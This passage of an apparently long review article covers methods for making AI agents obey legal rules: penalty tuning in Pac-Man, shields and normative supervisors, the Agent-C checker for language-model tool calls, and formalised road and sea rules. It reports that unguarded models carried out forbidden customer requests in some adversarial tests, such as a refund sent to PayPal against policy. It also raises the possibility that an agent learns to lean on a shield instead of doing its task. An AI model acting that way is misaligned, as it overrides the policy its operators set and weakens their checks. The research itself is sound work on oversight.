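Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 new agents for each set with each of two algorithms, and each agent played 10,000 games. The algorithms were a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The table gives averages per game for five of the six sets and for agents without rules.

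| Rules | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Missed deadlines | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts except the blue one | DQN | 0.05 | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| Eat no ghosts except the blue one | PPO | 0.02 | – | 88% | 963 |
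| Eat a ghost before 100 points | DQN | – | 0.12 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO | – | 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |
| The same, and stand still after eating one | DQN | 0.86 | 0.12 | 77% | 856 |
| The same, and stand still after eating one | PPO | 1.10 | 0.03 | 90% | 1,030 |

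The simple ban worked best. Breaches fell from about 3.7 per game to fewer than 0.01, or about one every 110 games for DQN and one every 210 for PPO. The score fell by more than 600 points, but the agents had given up eating ghosts worth over 700 points per game, and they won more often than before.

PPO agents underused their permission to eat the blue ghost, eating it only 0.7 times per game, compared with 1.8 times when there were no rules. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that these agents had trouble telling the two ghosts apart. The PPO agents broke few rules, but scored about 250 fewer points per game than the DQN agents, which used the permission fully.

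### When both rules cannot be obeyed

If one rule requires an agent to eat a ghost before it reaches 100 points and another forbids eating ghosts, the agent must break one of them to win. The deadline ranked higher, so the best outcome was to eat exactly one ghost. PPO came close, eating 1.03 ghosts on average and missing the deadline in about 4 percent of games. It won 82 percent of its games, compared with only 18 percent for DQN.

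The DQN agents ate a ghost in at most 9 percent of their games and missed the deadline in 41 percent. They avoided both penalties in the remaining half or so, which is possible only if the game ended before they reached the deadline of 100 points. Whether they had learned to do this or were playing badly, the violation counts alone would make them look more compliant than they were.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because the search had chosen the penalties using PPO agents. When the duty to stand still was added and the penalties were chosen for that set of rules, DQN won 77 percent of its games, so the conflict alone does not explain the failure.

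The search does not always find the best penalties either. In the sixth rule set, which combines the deadline with the ban and the permission, eating the blue ghost satisfies every rule. With the penalties the search selected, DQN agents missed the deadline in 17 percent of games and ate 0.21 forbidden ghosts per game, compared with 8 percent and 0.05 with alternative penalties.

### The car that never leaves the garage

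Neufeld and colleagues also abandoned strict priority in the 2026 paper. They imagine a self-driving car whose highest-ranked rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so under a strict ranking the car never leaves, however small the risk or important the trip. This problem did not appear in the merchant's small, predictable world, but it arises wherever chance can cause a breach of the top rule.

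Their alternative is to score each trained policy and keep the one with the highest score. The score is the agent's average reward, as a share of the maximum, plus the weighted share of possible breaches the agent avoids under each rule. The weight is b for rules of the lowest rank, b² for the next rank and so on, and two rules can have the same rank. If b is large enough, this gives the same result as the strict ranking. Their search used b = 10.

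Suppose two policies earn equal task rewards. Policy A commits 3 percent of the possible breaches of the top rule and 5 percent of those of the lower rule, while policy B commits 2 percent and 40 percent. With b = 10, A scores 100 × 0.97 + 10 × 0.95 = 106.5 and B scores 100 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.60 = 104, so the search selects A. A strict ranking would select B. The search selects B only when b exceeds 35.

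The Pac-Man results show the same trade-off. In the set where eating the blue ghost satisfies every rule, raising b reduced missed deadlines only slightly, but the agents ate many more forbidden ghosts.

This makes b an exchange rate between legal duties, but the method does not determine its value. Alcaraz makes a similar criticism of another way to relax a ranking, in which the agent keeps every action whose estimated value for a rule is above a threshold and then moves on to the next rule. He writes that the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary". For the incident agent, somebody would have to decide how many hours of missing logs are as bad as one late notification. Because that decision is expressed as a number, a lawyer can at least see it and dispute it.

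*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a tolerance instead. At each step, the agent keeps all actions whose expected cost on the higher-priority objective is within ε of the best, then chooses among them using the next objective. If a careful trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision and a reckless one has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a tolerance of one in 100,000 allows the careful trip but rules out the reckless one. But the agent can use the tolerance again at every step, so over 100 steps the added risk could reach 100 times the intended amount.

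Sometimes it is better to change the rule. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, which Cooter treated as a price. Under negligence, they are liable only if they take too little care, which he treated as a sanction. A rule against collisions resembles strict liability, and no car on the road can be sure of obeying it. A rule about speed, distance and braking is closer to negligence. Even under a strict ranking, a car can leave the garage and comply with it almost all the time. Chance can still cause a breach, such as when another driver cuts in and shortens the gap, so the rule would need an exception for that case.

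## How can a rule be enforced while the agent is acting?

Penalties lower an agent's reward for breaking a rule but do not prevent it from doing so. The most compliant Pac-Man agents that Neufeld and colleagues trained, which learned from images of the game, still ate a forbidden ghost about once every 1,100 games. A company that cannot accept such a rate can place a second program between the agent and its environment to check each action before it takes effect.

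### Filtering and correcting

One such program is a shield. As Neufeld and colleagues describe it, the designer starts with a temporal formula and a simplified model of the environment, including the behaviour of any adversaries. A program then computes, for each state and action, the probability that the agent will later break the rule. The shield blocks actions for which this probability is too high and allows the rest.

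Suppose that, without a shield, the incident agent would wipe an infected server that holds logs the company must preserve. With "pre-shielding", the shield removes "wipe" from the list of actions before the agent chooses, so the agent takes its next-best option. With "post-shielding", the agent chooses first, and the shield replaces "wipe" with something lawful, such as "isolate". Post-shielding needs to check only the chosen action unless that action breaks a rule. The shield must then pick a replacement, which may not be the best one for the agent's task.

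### The normative supervisor

The normative supervisor, which Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced in 2021, works much like a pre-shield but needs no model of the environment. It reasons with defeasible deontic logic, so it can handle exceptions and conflicting rules. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, sets out what it does at each step:

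1. It turns the labels of the present state into facts and combines them with the rules. It also adds that the agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to take one action forbids all the others.
2. The theorem prover SPINdle derives the obligations and prohibitions that follow.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.
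4. If no action remains, a second algorithm counts the rules that each action conflicts with and keeps the actions with the fewest conflicts.

This version recognises a breach only if the prover can show that the action itself is forbidden, which causes problems when there are several ways to comply. Suppose bandits attack the merchant, who must negotiate, and both handing over its goods and singing count as negotiating. If the designer turns this into a separate duty for each action, the duty to hand over the goods forbids singing and the duty to sing forbids handing over the goods. The rules then conflict, even though either action would satisfy the duty to negotiate.

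Neufeld fixes this by testing the actions one at a time. The revised program adds an action to the facts and counts the obligations that the prover cannot show are met. If the merchant is also forbidden to be in the dangerous area, fighting counts as two breaches, while singing and handing over the goods count as one each. The supervisor therefore allows the merchant to sing or hand over the goods.

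Neufeld and colleagues report that the original supervisor reduced breaches in Pac-Man to an average of 0.02 per game in one test and 0.04 in another. Agents trained with penalties had similar results, but the supervisor was tested in a larger maze, where ghosts were easier to avoid. All the remaining breaches happened in what Neufeld calls "normative deadlock", where every available action breaks a rule.

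The supervisor can cause such deadlocks because the agent plans without knowing the rules. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route leads through a private road it is not allowed to enter. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance and makes it turn round, which wastes time. If the road to the entrance is one-way, the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally. A car that had considered the rule when planning would have taken another route. In a smaller version of Pac-Man, adding the supervisor sharply reduced the agent's score and the share of games it won.

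### Using the supervisor as a teacher

An agent can learn to avoid deadlocks if the supervisor judges its actions during training. Neufeld (2022) proposed this as "norm-guided reinforcement learning" in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. The agent receives a penalty for each non-compliant action and learns to predict these penalties separately from its task reward. It then ranks compliance above the task.

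With this ranking, the size of the penalty does not matter, because the agent never weighs penalties against task reward. Multiplying every penalty by ten leaves the order of the policies unchanged. The method therefore avoids the search for penalties that a restraining bolt requires, but it brings back the problem of the car that never leaves the garage. Neufeld acknowledges that the method cannot yet let an urgent task take priority over a norm.

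A single penalty for any non-compliant action also hides differences between breaches. In a dangerous area, the merchant received the same penalty whether it fought or handed over its goods, so it fought. Neufeld's 2024 version therefore chooses actions in three stages:

1. Keep the actions that lead to the fewest expected non-compliant steps over the whole run, with later steps discounted.
2. Among those, keep the actions that break the fewest rules now.
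3. Among those, take the action with the highest expected task reward.

The merchant now handed over its goods. On a map with four dangerous areas, it also chose to enter the second, because the detour around it led through two more. A supervisor that compared only immediate breaches would have sent the merchant on the detour.

The first stage counts the steps that contain a breach, however many rules the agent breaks in each. If the incident agent had to break either five duties in one hour or one duty in each of two consecutive hours, it would normally break the five. The second stage counts individual breaches, but only to settle ties.

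Running a theorem prover at every training step is also slow. The time for one run grows only in proportion to the number of rules and facts, but training may need millions of runs. Neufeld instead computes the number of breaches in advance for every combination of relevant labels and actions, and stores the results in a table called a "normative filter". For the merchant, building the table took 484 milliseconds, and training for 3,000 games then took 21 milliseconds instead of 4,542. The total is about a ninth of the original time. The table doubles with each additional label that the rules mention, so this method saves time only if the rules mention few labels.

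### Why a deadline slips through

Neufeld notes that neither the supervisor nor the filter can handle temporal obligations. Under the 72-hour deadline in Article 33, for example, the incident agent breaks no rule by waiting in hour 10, hour 40 or hour 70, even if the notification still needs several hours of work. A filter that looks for immediate breaches therefore allows the agent to wait every time. Once the deadline has passed without a notification, the filter can report the breach, but it is too late to prevent it.

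To block an idle hour, the filter has to compare the time left with the time the agent is likely to need. An automaton that counts the hours is not enough, because it would track the two hours that remain but not the six hours the work takes.

### The latest safe start

Suppose the notification requires six successful hours of work, and each hour succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An hour might fail because a server is offline or a colleague does not answer. Let f(k, n) be the chance of finishing when k successful hours are still needed and n hours remain, if the agent works in every one of them. Then

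f(k, n) = 0.9 f(k − 1, n − 1) + 0.1 f(k, n − 1),

with f(0, n) = 1, because the work is done, and f(k, 0) = 0 for k above zero, because time has run out.

| Hours left when work starts | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.531 |
| 7 | 0.850 |
| 8 | 0.962 |
| 9 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.998 |

A shield with a 1 percent risk limit lets the agent wait when ten hours are left, because nine hours are still enough. When nine are left, waiting would reduce the chance of finishing to 0.962, so the shield must make the agent work. The latest safe start is therefore hour 63.

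If the first hour of work fails, the agent needs six successful hours and has eight left. Even if it works every hour, its risk of missing the deadline is now almost 4 percent. A shield that blocks every action with a risk above 1 percent would leave the agent no action to take, so the shield needs a fallback. Here, the fallback is to allow only the action with the lowest risk.

The shield can also allow too much risk after early successes. After three successful hours in a row, the agent needs three more and has six left. If it waits for an hour, its chance of finishing is still 0.991, so the shield lets it wait. But the shield recalculates the risk each hour as if the agent will work from then on. An agent that starts at the last safe moment and then waits whenever the shield allows it will therefore miss the deadline about 2.1 percent of the time, twice the intended limit. Forbidding the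 agent to wait once it has started keeps the risk at 0.8 percent.

All these figures depend on a model of the environment. The supervisor needs only a labelling function, which identifies what is true now, but the shield also needs the amount of work remaining and the probability that an hour of work succeeds. If the true success rate is 0.8 instead of 0.9, an agent that starts with nine hours left misses the deadline 8.6 percent of the time. The estimated risk is also too low if failures cluster, for example when one outage blocks several hours in a row.

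With a reliable model, a designer can convert the deadline into a rule that the supervisor can enforce. The agent must work on the notification whenever it is unfinished and nine hours or fewer remain. This is a punctual obligation, so the supervisor can detect a breach immediately. The rule is stricter than the 72-hour limit, because an agent that starts with seven hours left and finishes in time breaks the rule but meets the deadline. However, the rule does not enforce the duty to notify "without undue delay".

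### Repairing a policy with a planner

In 2025, Adam and Eiter used answer set programming, in which the designer describes a problem in logical rules and a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy them. As Neufeld and colleagues explain, the solver looks for a "policy fix", a plan that makes the agent comply while changing its decisions as little as possible. Unlike the supervisor, the solver can plan several steps ahead. A related method, OFTEN-DEEPRL, builds these fixes into the training of neural networks.

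Both methods need an abstract model of the environment, and both cover only maintenance obligations. They could in principle protect the company's logs during an investigation, but they could not make the agent notify the authority by a deadline.

Neufeld and colleagues compared both with their restraining-bolt agents in Pac-Man under the ban on eating ghosts, with and without the exception for the blue ghost.

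| Method | Breaches per game, no ghosts | Score | Breaches per game, blue ghost allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.05 | 1,214 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.02 | 963 |

Training with penalties clearly did better on the simple ban, but the results for the rule with an exception are mixed. The agents with restraining bolts also had more training experience, but the planner makes each training step slower, and someone has to write the model it uses.

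### Checking a language model's tool calls

An agent built on a large language model acts by calling tools, such as a function that looks up an order or issues a refund. Many rules for these agents concern the sequence of actions. For example, a customer service agent must confirm a customer's identity before it accesses their account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules as the model writes each call.

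Agent-C's rule language includes "Before", "After" and "Seq" for sequences, and "Forall" and "Exists" for conditions on individual calls. For the Council's proposed rule on trade secrets, a designer might write

Before(disclose(secret = s), True, adopt_measures(secret = t), s == t).

This means the agent must adopt measures for a secret before disclosing it. ("True" means the rule applies to every secret.) Because the rule refers to the contents of each call, one formula covers any number of secrets. In plain LTLf, each secret would need its own labels and automaton.

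Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic and then proceeds as follows:

1. The language model writes a call, with the name of the tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and looks up any facts the rules need, such as who placed an order.
3. A solver called Z3 checks whether the extended trace can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If it can, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another. After a set number of failed attempts, the model receives an error message.

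Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and continue from there if it has access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. Companies that sell access to their models usually do not provide all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the beginning. The small open model Qwen3-8B completed 42 percent of retail tasks with the first method and 37 percent with the second. It also produced 40 percent less text with the first method.

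### What the tests found

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service cases, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. They added 17 adversarial cases to each group, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Another language model played the customer.

The table compares Agent-C with two existing safeguards, showing results as percentages of runs. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge whether each call follows a policy written in English, while AgentSpec uses hand-written rules to block calls. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, and "harm" means the agent carried out the forbidden request.

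| Model | Safeguard | Shop: no breach | Shop: completed | Airline: no breach | Airline: completed | Adversarial shop cases: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 38 | 26 | 35 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77 | 10 | 69 | 17 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84 | 37 | 79 | 39 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53 | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93 | 77 | 70 | 42 | 29 |
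| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80 | 100 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | None | 92 | 71 | 71 | 38 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 74 | 100 | 43 | 0 |

The solver only lets through calls that satisfy the encoded policy, so the 100 percent figures confirm that the software works as designed. The completion rates are more informative, because a safeguard could prevent every breach by blocking every call. Agent-C raised these rates for all three models, although AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks with Qwen3-32B.

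The harm rates are imprecise because there were so few adversarial cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 29 percent, for example, is 5 cases out of 17. In one case, that model tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, even though the policy in its instructions required the refund to go back to the original credit card. The commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently without a safeguard.

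Agent-C increased the time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B by 44 percent, from 333 seconds to 480. DynaGuard took slightly longer still and used more memory, because it runs a second language model.

Writing the rules may also require less expertise than it seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy from English into rules, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same results with these as with the hand-written ones. But the test covered only one short policy, which had no terms as open as "undue delay".

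### Rules the solver cannot enforce

Agent-C is much better at enforcing what must come before an action than what must come after it. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. While the session continues, the agent could still close the file, so the solver does not reject its other actions under this rule. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. The proof that complete runs comply covers only runs that end without this error.

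A 72-hour deadline is even harder to enforce. The language orders events by their position in the trace and has no clock. A designer could let the rules look up the time, which would detect a late notification when the agent tries to send it. But the solver runs only when the model proposes a call or ends the session, so the deadline can pass without a check if the agent does nothing.

The solver also does not check what the model writes to the customer. If the agent has lawfully retrieved an address, rules about tool calls cannot stop it from sending that address to the wrong person, unless sending the message is itself a tool call.

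The trace can also be wrong. For rules that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records approval. The language model calls this tool itself, so the solver can verify that the model recorded an approval, but not that the customer gave one.

### Combining training with run-time checks

A rule is easier to change when a separate program enforces it than when the agent has learned it. If the deadline moves from 72 to 96 hours, a designer can update a shield without retraining the agent. A supervisor can also record the facts, the rules in force and the available actions whenever a breach occurs. A trained agent's estimates of future reward contain no such record. Neufeld suggests producing one by running the supervisor again whenever the trained agent chooses an action that the filter counts as a breach.

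Training is better at keeping the agent out of situations where it has no lawful option. In Neufeld's earlier Pac-Man experiments, agents that learned from the supervisor and kept it while playing faced fewer unavoidable breaches than agents that had it only while playing, and they played much better.

For Article 33, the company could train the agent to start the notification early and use a shield to force it to work on the notification from hour 63 if it has not started by then. If the shield is active from the start of training, the agent will rarely be penalized for missing a deadline. It may then learn to restore servers for 63 hours and let the shield start the notification. The designer can prevent this by training the agent without the shield first, or by giving it a small penalty each time the shield intervenes.

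## What has happened when enacted traffic and navigation rules were encoded?

With the merchant game, Pac-Man and the invented privacy act, researchers could pick rules that suited their methods. Enacted law is harder to encode because its wording leaves open questions that researchers must settle before they can write it as a formula. At the Technical University of Munich, Matthias Althoff and several co-authors have worked through such questions for German road traffic law and the international rules on avoiding collisions at sea.

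### From a statute to a formula

Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop if it suddenly brakes. It also forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turned the subsection into two rules. They drew on the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing any logic, they restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it.

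Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, had earlier divided this kind of work into two steps. Codifying a rule fixes its logical structure, and concretising it gives each term a measurable meaning. Slightly simplified, the codified distance rule is

□((same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ ¬recent cut-in) → safe distance).

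The exception for cut-ins is part of the condition, as are the exceptions in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020). *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work on Queensland's overtaking rules that instead ranks the rules by priority.

The structure is simple, and most of the legal choices lie in the terms. To define "safe distance", Maierhofer and colleagues calculate where both vehicles would come to rest if the one in front braked as hard as it could and the one behind did the same after a short reaction time:

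d = v²/2b + vt − u²/2c.

Here v is the speed of the rear vehicle, b its strongest braking and t its reaction time, and u and c are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle in front. The evaluation uses 10 m/s² for b, 10.5 m/s² for c and 0.3 seconds for t. If both vehicles travel at 130 km/h, the required distance is 65.2 + 10.8 − 62.1, or about 14 metres. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits a computer, but with one second, which is more realistic for a person, the distance would be about 39 metres.

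The second choice concerns a driver who keeps a safe distance until another car cuts into the gap. The formula gives this driver three seconds to restore the distance, starting when the other car first overlaps the driver's lane while steering towards it. During those three seconds, the driver may follow five metres behind at 130 km/h without breaching the formula, even if they don't try to slow down. Maierhofer and colleagues list the three seconds among their "user-defined parameters" and cite no legal source for the number.

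The third choice was to allow only this exception in the formula, although the words "as a rule" in the statute leave room for others.

### What recorded drivers did

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each lasting several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
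| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not impede the flow of traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave a lane for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

The perfect scores mean little, because the situations that would test those rules did not occur in the recordings. The breach rates for the other rules add up to about 65 percent, and 63 percent of vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most 2 percent broke more than one. Oddly, this means almost no drivers both followed too closely and drove too fast.

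The low score for distance could reflect bad driving or a bad encoding. The formula assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is generous to human drivers, so it isn't too strict for cars that follow each other at a constant speed. But the required distance grows quickly when a driver closes in on a slower car, perhaps before overtaking. A car doing 130 km/h behind one doing 100 km/h must keep 39 metres away. The "always" operator also counts a single moment below the required distance as a breach, though a court might excuse such a moment under the words "as a rule". Longer recordings would presumably have shown even fewer compliant drivers.

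One printed formula, the definition of unnecessary braking, contains a mistake. It links "the car is braking" to the remaining conditions with "if … then" instead of "and", so a car that is not braking counts as braking unnecessarily. The software must have used a different version, since it reported that almost 95 percent of drivers complied.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an autonomous vehicle records the scene and can apply a precise rule. They add that such vehicles react faster than people and can therefore obey the law strictly without disrupting traffic. However, the recordings of drivers suggest that an agent trained to imitate them would learn to break the law, and that one that keeps a lawful distance will leave gaps that other drivers may fill.

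### Stop signs and yellow lights

Two years later, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did the same for junctions. Their rule for stop signs is roughly

□((passes stop line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) → O □[0,3s](standstill ∧ line ahead)),

where O means "at some earlier time". The StVO says that a driver must stop and give way. In the formula, this becomes three seconds at no more than 0.1 m/s, with the line less than one metre ahead. A driver who stops completely for two seconds, sees an empty road and moves off has broken the formula but probably not the law.

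The rule on yellow lights has a firmer legal basis, because Maierhofer and colleagues could cite several court decisions. The driver must stop if the car can do so before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s², which is again a user-defined parameter.

At two recorded junctions, about 90 percent of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, but most of them complied automatically because they never passed a stop sign. If one vehicle in five had passed a sign, for example, the 10 percent that broke the rule would be half of those it applied to. Some of the drivers who broke the rule rolled through slowly, which is a breach on any reading. Others stopped on the line or just after it, which a police officer might overlook.

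### Collision rules as a state machine

These formulas were used to judge drivers after the fact, but formulas can also restrict an agent as it learns. Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS), when two motor vessels are on a collision course because their paths cross or one is overtaking the other, the "give-way" vessel must turn out of the way and the "stand-on" vessel must keep its course and speed. If they meet head-on, both must turn right.

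Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, used these rules to train an agent that steers a simulated 175-metre container ship. Simplified, their rule for a give-way vessel in a crossing is

□(crossing → (◇[0,130s] right turn ∧ ◇[60s,200s] ¬collision course)).

The times come from allowing 60 seconds to see whether the encounter persists and 70 seconds to manoeuvre. The turn must be at least 20 degrees so that the other crew can recognise it.

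Krasowski and Althoff then built a state machine that tracks which rule applies. It serves the same purpose as the automata in earlier examples, but its transitions depend on the positions and speeds of both ships. The agent chooses from combinations of seven accelerations and seven turning rates, and each state limits which combinations are allowed.

| State | When it applies | Actions left to the agent |
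|---|---|---|
| No encounter | The ships are not on a collision course | All normal actions |
| Stand-on | The other ship has to give way | Keep course and speed |
| Crossing or head-on | The agent has to give way | Right turns that pass a check |
| Overtaking | The agent has to give way | Turns to one side that pass a check |
| Emergency | The other ship could hit the agent's ship within 180 seconds | A fixed emergency manoeuvre |

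The check on turns is a search:

1. The program takes a turn that changes the ship's course by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds and simulates it, assuming that the other ship keeps its course and speed.
2. If the ships stay clear of each other and are no longer on a collision course, the turn passes.
3. Otherwise the program adds another 40 seconds, in which the ship either keeps turning or straightens out, and checks again.
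4. If nothing works within 200 seconds, the program rejects the turn.

The state machine and the search together act as a pre-shield. To detect emergencies, the program computes every position the other ship could reach within its limits of speed and acceleration, without assuming that it obeys the rules. It then compares these positions with the path of the agent's own ship on a steady course.

### What the agents did at sea

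Krasowski and Althoff compared three types of agent. The baseline received a penalty for collisions but learned nothing else about the rules. The "rule-reward" agent also received a penalty at each step, based on the other ship's direction, closing speed and distance. The third agent had the same rewards as the second but trained with the shield.

The researchers trained ten agents of each type for three million steps on 1,400 invented encounters and tested them on 600 others. They also took 49 close encounters from ship-tracking data recorded off the US coast in January 2019 and replaced one ship in each with an agent.

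| Agent | Shield in the test | Invented: reached goal | Invented: collided | Invented: breaches per run | Recorded: reached goal | Recorded: collided | Recorded: breaches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Rule-reward | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Baseline | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule-reward | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
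| Trained with shield | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

The breach count includes every ten-second step in which a stand-on ship fails to keep its course, so one long mistake can count many times. When the shield is active, a count of zero, as Agent-C had, shows only that the software works as designed.

The absence of collisions is better evidence, since no proof guaranteed it. The difference is large in the invented encounters, where about 3 percent of runs without the shield ended in a collision. In the recorded encounters, the rate of 0.41 percent represents only two collisions in 490 runs for each type of agent, too few to show much.

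Adding the shield only after training cut the share of successful runs in the invented encounters by almost half. Krasowski and Althoff suspect the shield forced the agents into situations that were rare in training. Agents trained with the shield reached their goal about as often as the unshielded baseline. This fits Neufeld's results with the normative supervisor in Pac-Man. In the recorded encounters, which were easier, adding the shield after training made little difference.

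The rule-reward agent's penalty rose as another ship approached, whether or not the agent was breaking a rule, and its settings came from an earlier paper. Its results therefore do not show that penalties are useless for enforcing maritime law. A normative restraining bolt would have been a fairer test of penalties.

### What "provable" covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that their state machine follows the formalised rules and that the agent can choose only actions the state machine allows. The proof assumes open sea without fixed obstacles or traffic lanes, exactly two power-driven ships, and no rule in force at the start. It also assumes the agent knows the other ship's position and speed without error.

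The limit to two ships comes from the law itself. When three ships meet, COLREGS can require one to keep its course for the second and turn away from the third, without specifying which duty prevails. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that regulators would have to fill this gap before anyone could prove compliance in heavier traffic.

COLREGS also do not define how a ship must minimise the risk of collision when the other ship fails to give way. Krasowski and Althoff designed three emergency manoeuvres for the agent's ship: turning 90 degrees, steering behind the other ship and accelerating away. They state that they cannot verify whether these minimise the risk. The other ships in the tests did not respond to the agent, so whenever the agent had the stand-on role, these unverified manoeuvres had to prevent the collision. The shielded agent spent about 6 percent of its time in emergency manoeuvres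 in the invented encounters.

The designers also have to tune the time limits and angles by hand so that a lawful action always exists, and they have not yet proved that their values achieve this. COLREGS require a safe speed, which depends on visibility, traffic and the state of the sea. The formal version requires only that the ship stay below a maximum speed, which the simulated ship cannot exceed, so the rule has no effect.

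### Translating rules by machine

Encoding rules this way takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) asked language models to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. They assembled 50 rules, mainly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, and gave each model two worked examples. GPT-4 translated 72.91 percent of the rules correctly when the examples showed the reasoning step by step, and 43.75 percent when they showed only the answers. These percentages match 35 and 21 out of 48 rules, presumably the 50 minus the two examples. On six maritime rules, the system got half right.

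GPT-4's formulas were all syntactically correct, so a syntax checker would have accepted every wrong one. Most errors were in the logical connectives. For instance, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", where the "and" has to be encoded as "or" because no car is at both at once. Only the GPT models got this right.

The models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably score higher, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on a shop's customer service policy suggest. But Manas and colleagues had already removed much of the legal difficulty. The StVO says that drivers may only go as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. Before the test, people replaced phrases like this with concrete ones such as "speed less than the maximum speed limit". That reading is doubtful, because a driver on an icy road can lose control well below the limit. A model that translated the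 simplified sentence perfectly would reproduce the mistake.

Alcaraz's pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, starts from decisions instead of legal text. Advisors represent the parties with an interest in the agent's behaviour, such as its user, its manufacturer and law enforcement. They argue about whether a norm applies in the present state. For example, a medical emergency might be an argument against applying a speeding ban, but the presence of an ambulance might defeat that argument and restore the ban. If the norm still applies and the agent has broken it, the agent learns from that judgement.

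A second algorithm extracts the arguments from data by looking for reasons that explain an advisor's past decisions. Court rulings could in principle serve as such data and might show when judges excuse a short following distance, but someone would first have to describe every case in terms of the same facts. Alcaraz tested the agents in variants of a small simulated taxi world and left formal guarantees to future work. Alcaraz also notes that people often have to write the norms themselves.

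### Why roads and seas are easier

Traffic rules are easier to encode than most law because their main terms refer to things that sensors can measure. A car can calculate its distance to the car ahead many times a second, but no instrument measures whether a company is "aware" of a data breach or whether a risk to customers is "unlikely".

Physics also limits what other people can do. A ship with a top speed of 10 m/s cannot travel more than 1,800 metres in three minutes, so a program can prepare for everything its crew might try. Nothing similar limits what a hacker might do in the 72 hours after a breach. The periods are also shorter, and the 200 seconds allowed for a give-way manoeuvre are only 20 steps for the agent.

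Finally, anyone can film motorway traffic, so researchers can use recordings of thousands of vehicles to find where ordinary driving departs from a formula and ask which of the two is wrong. By contrast, a company's hour-by-hour record of how it handled a data breach is usually confidential.

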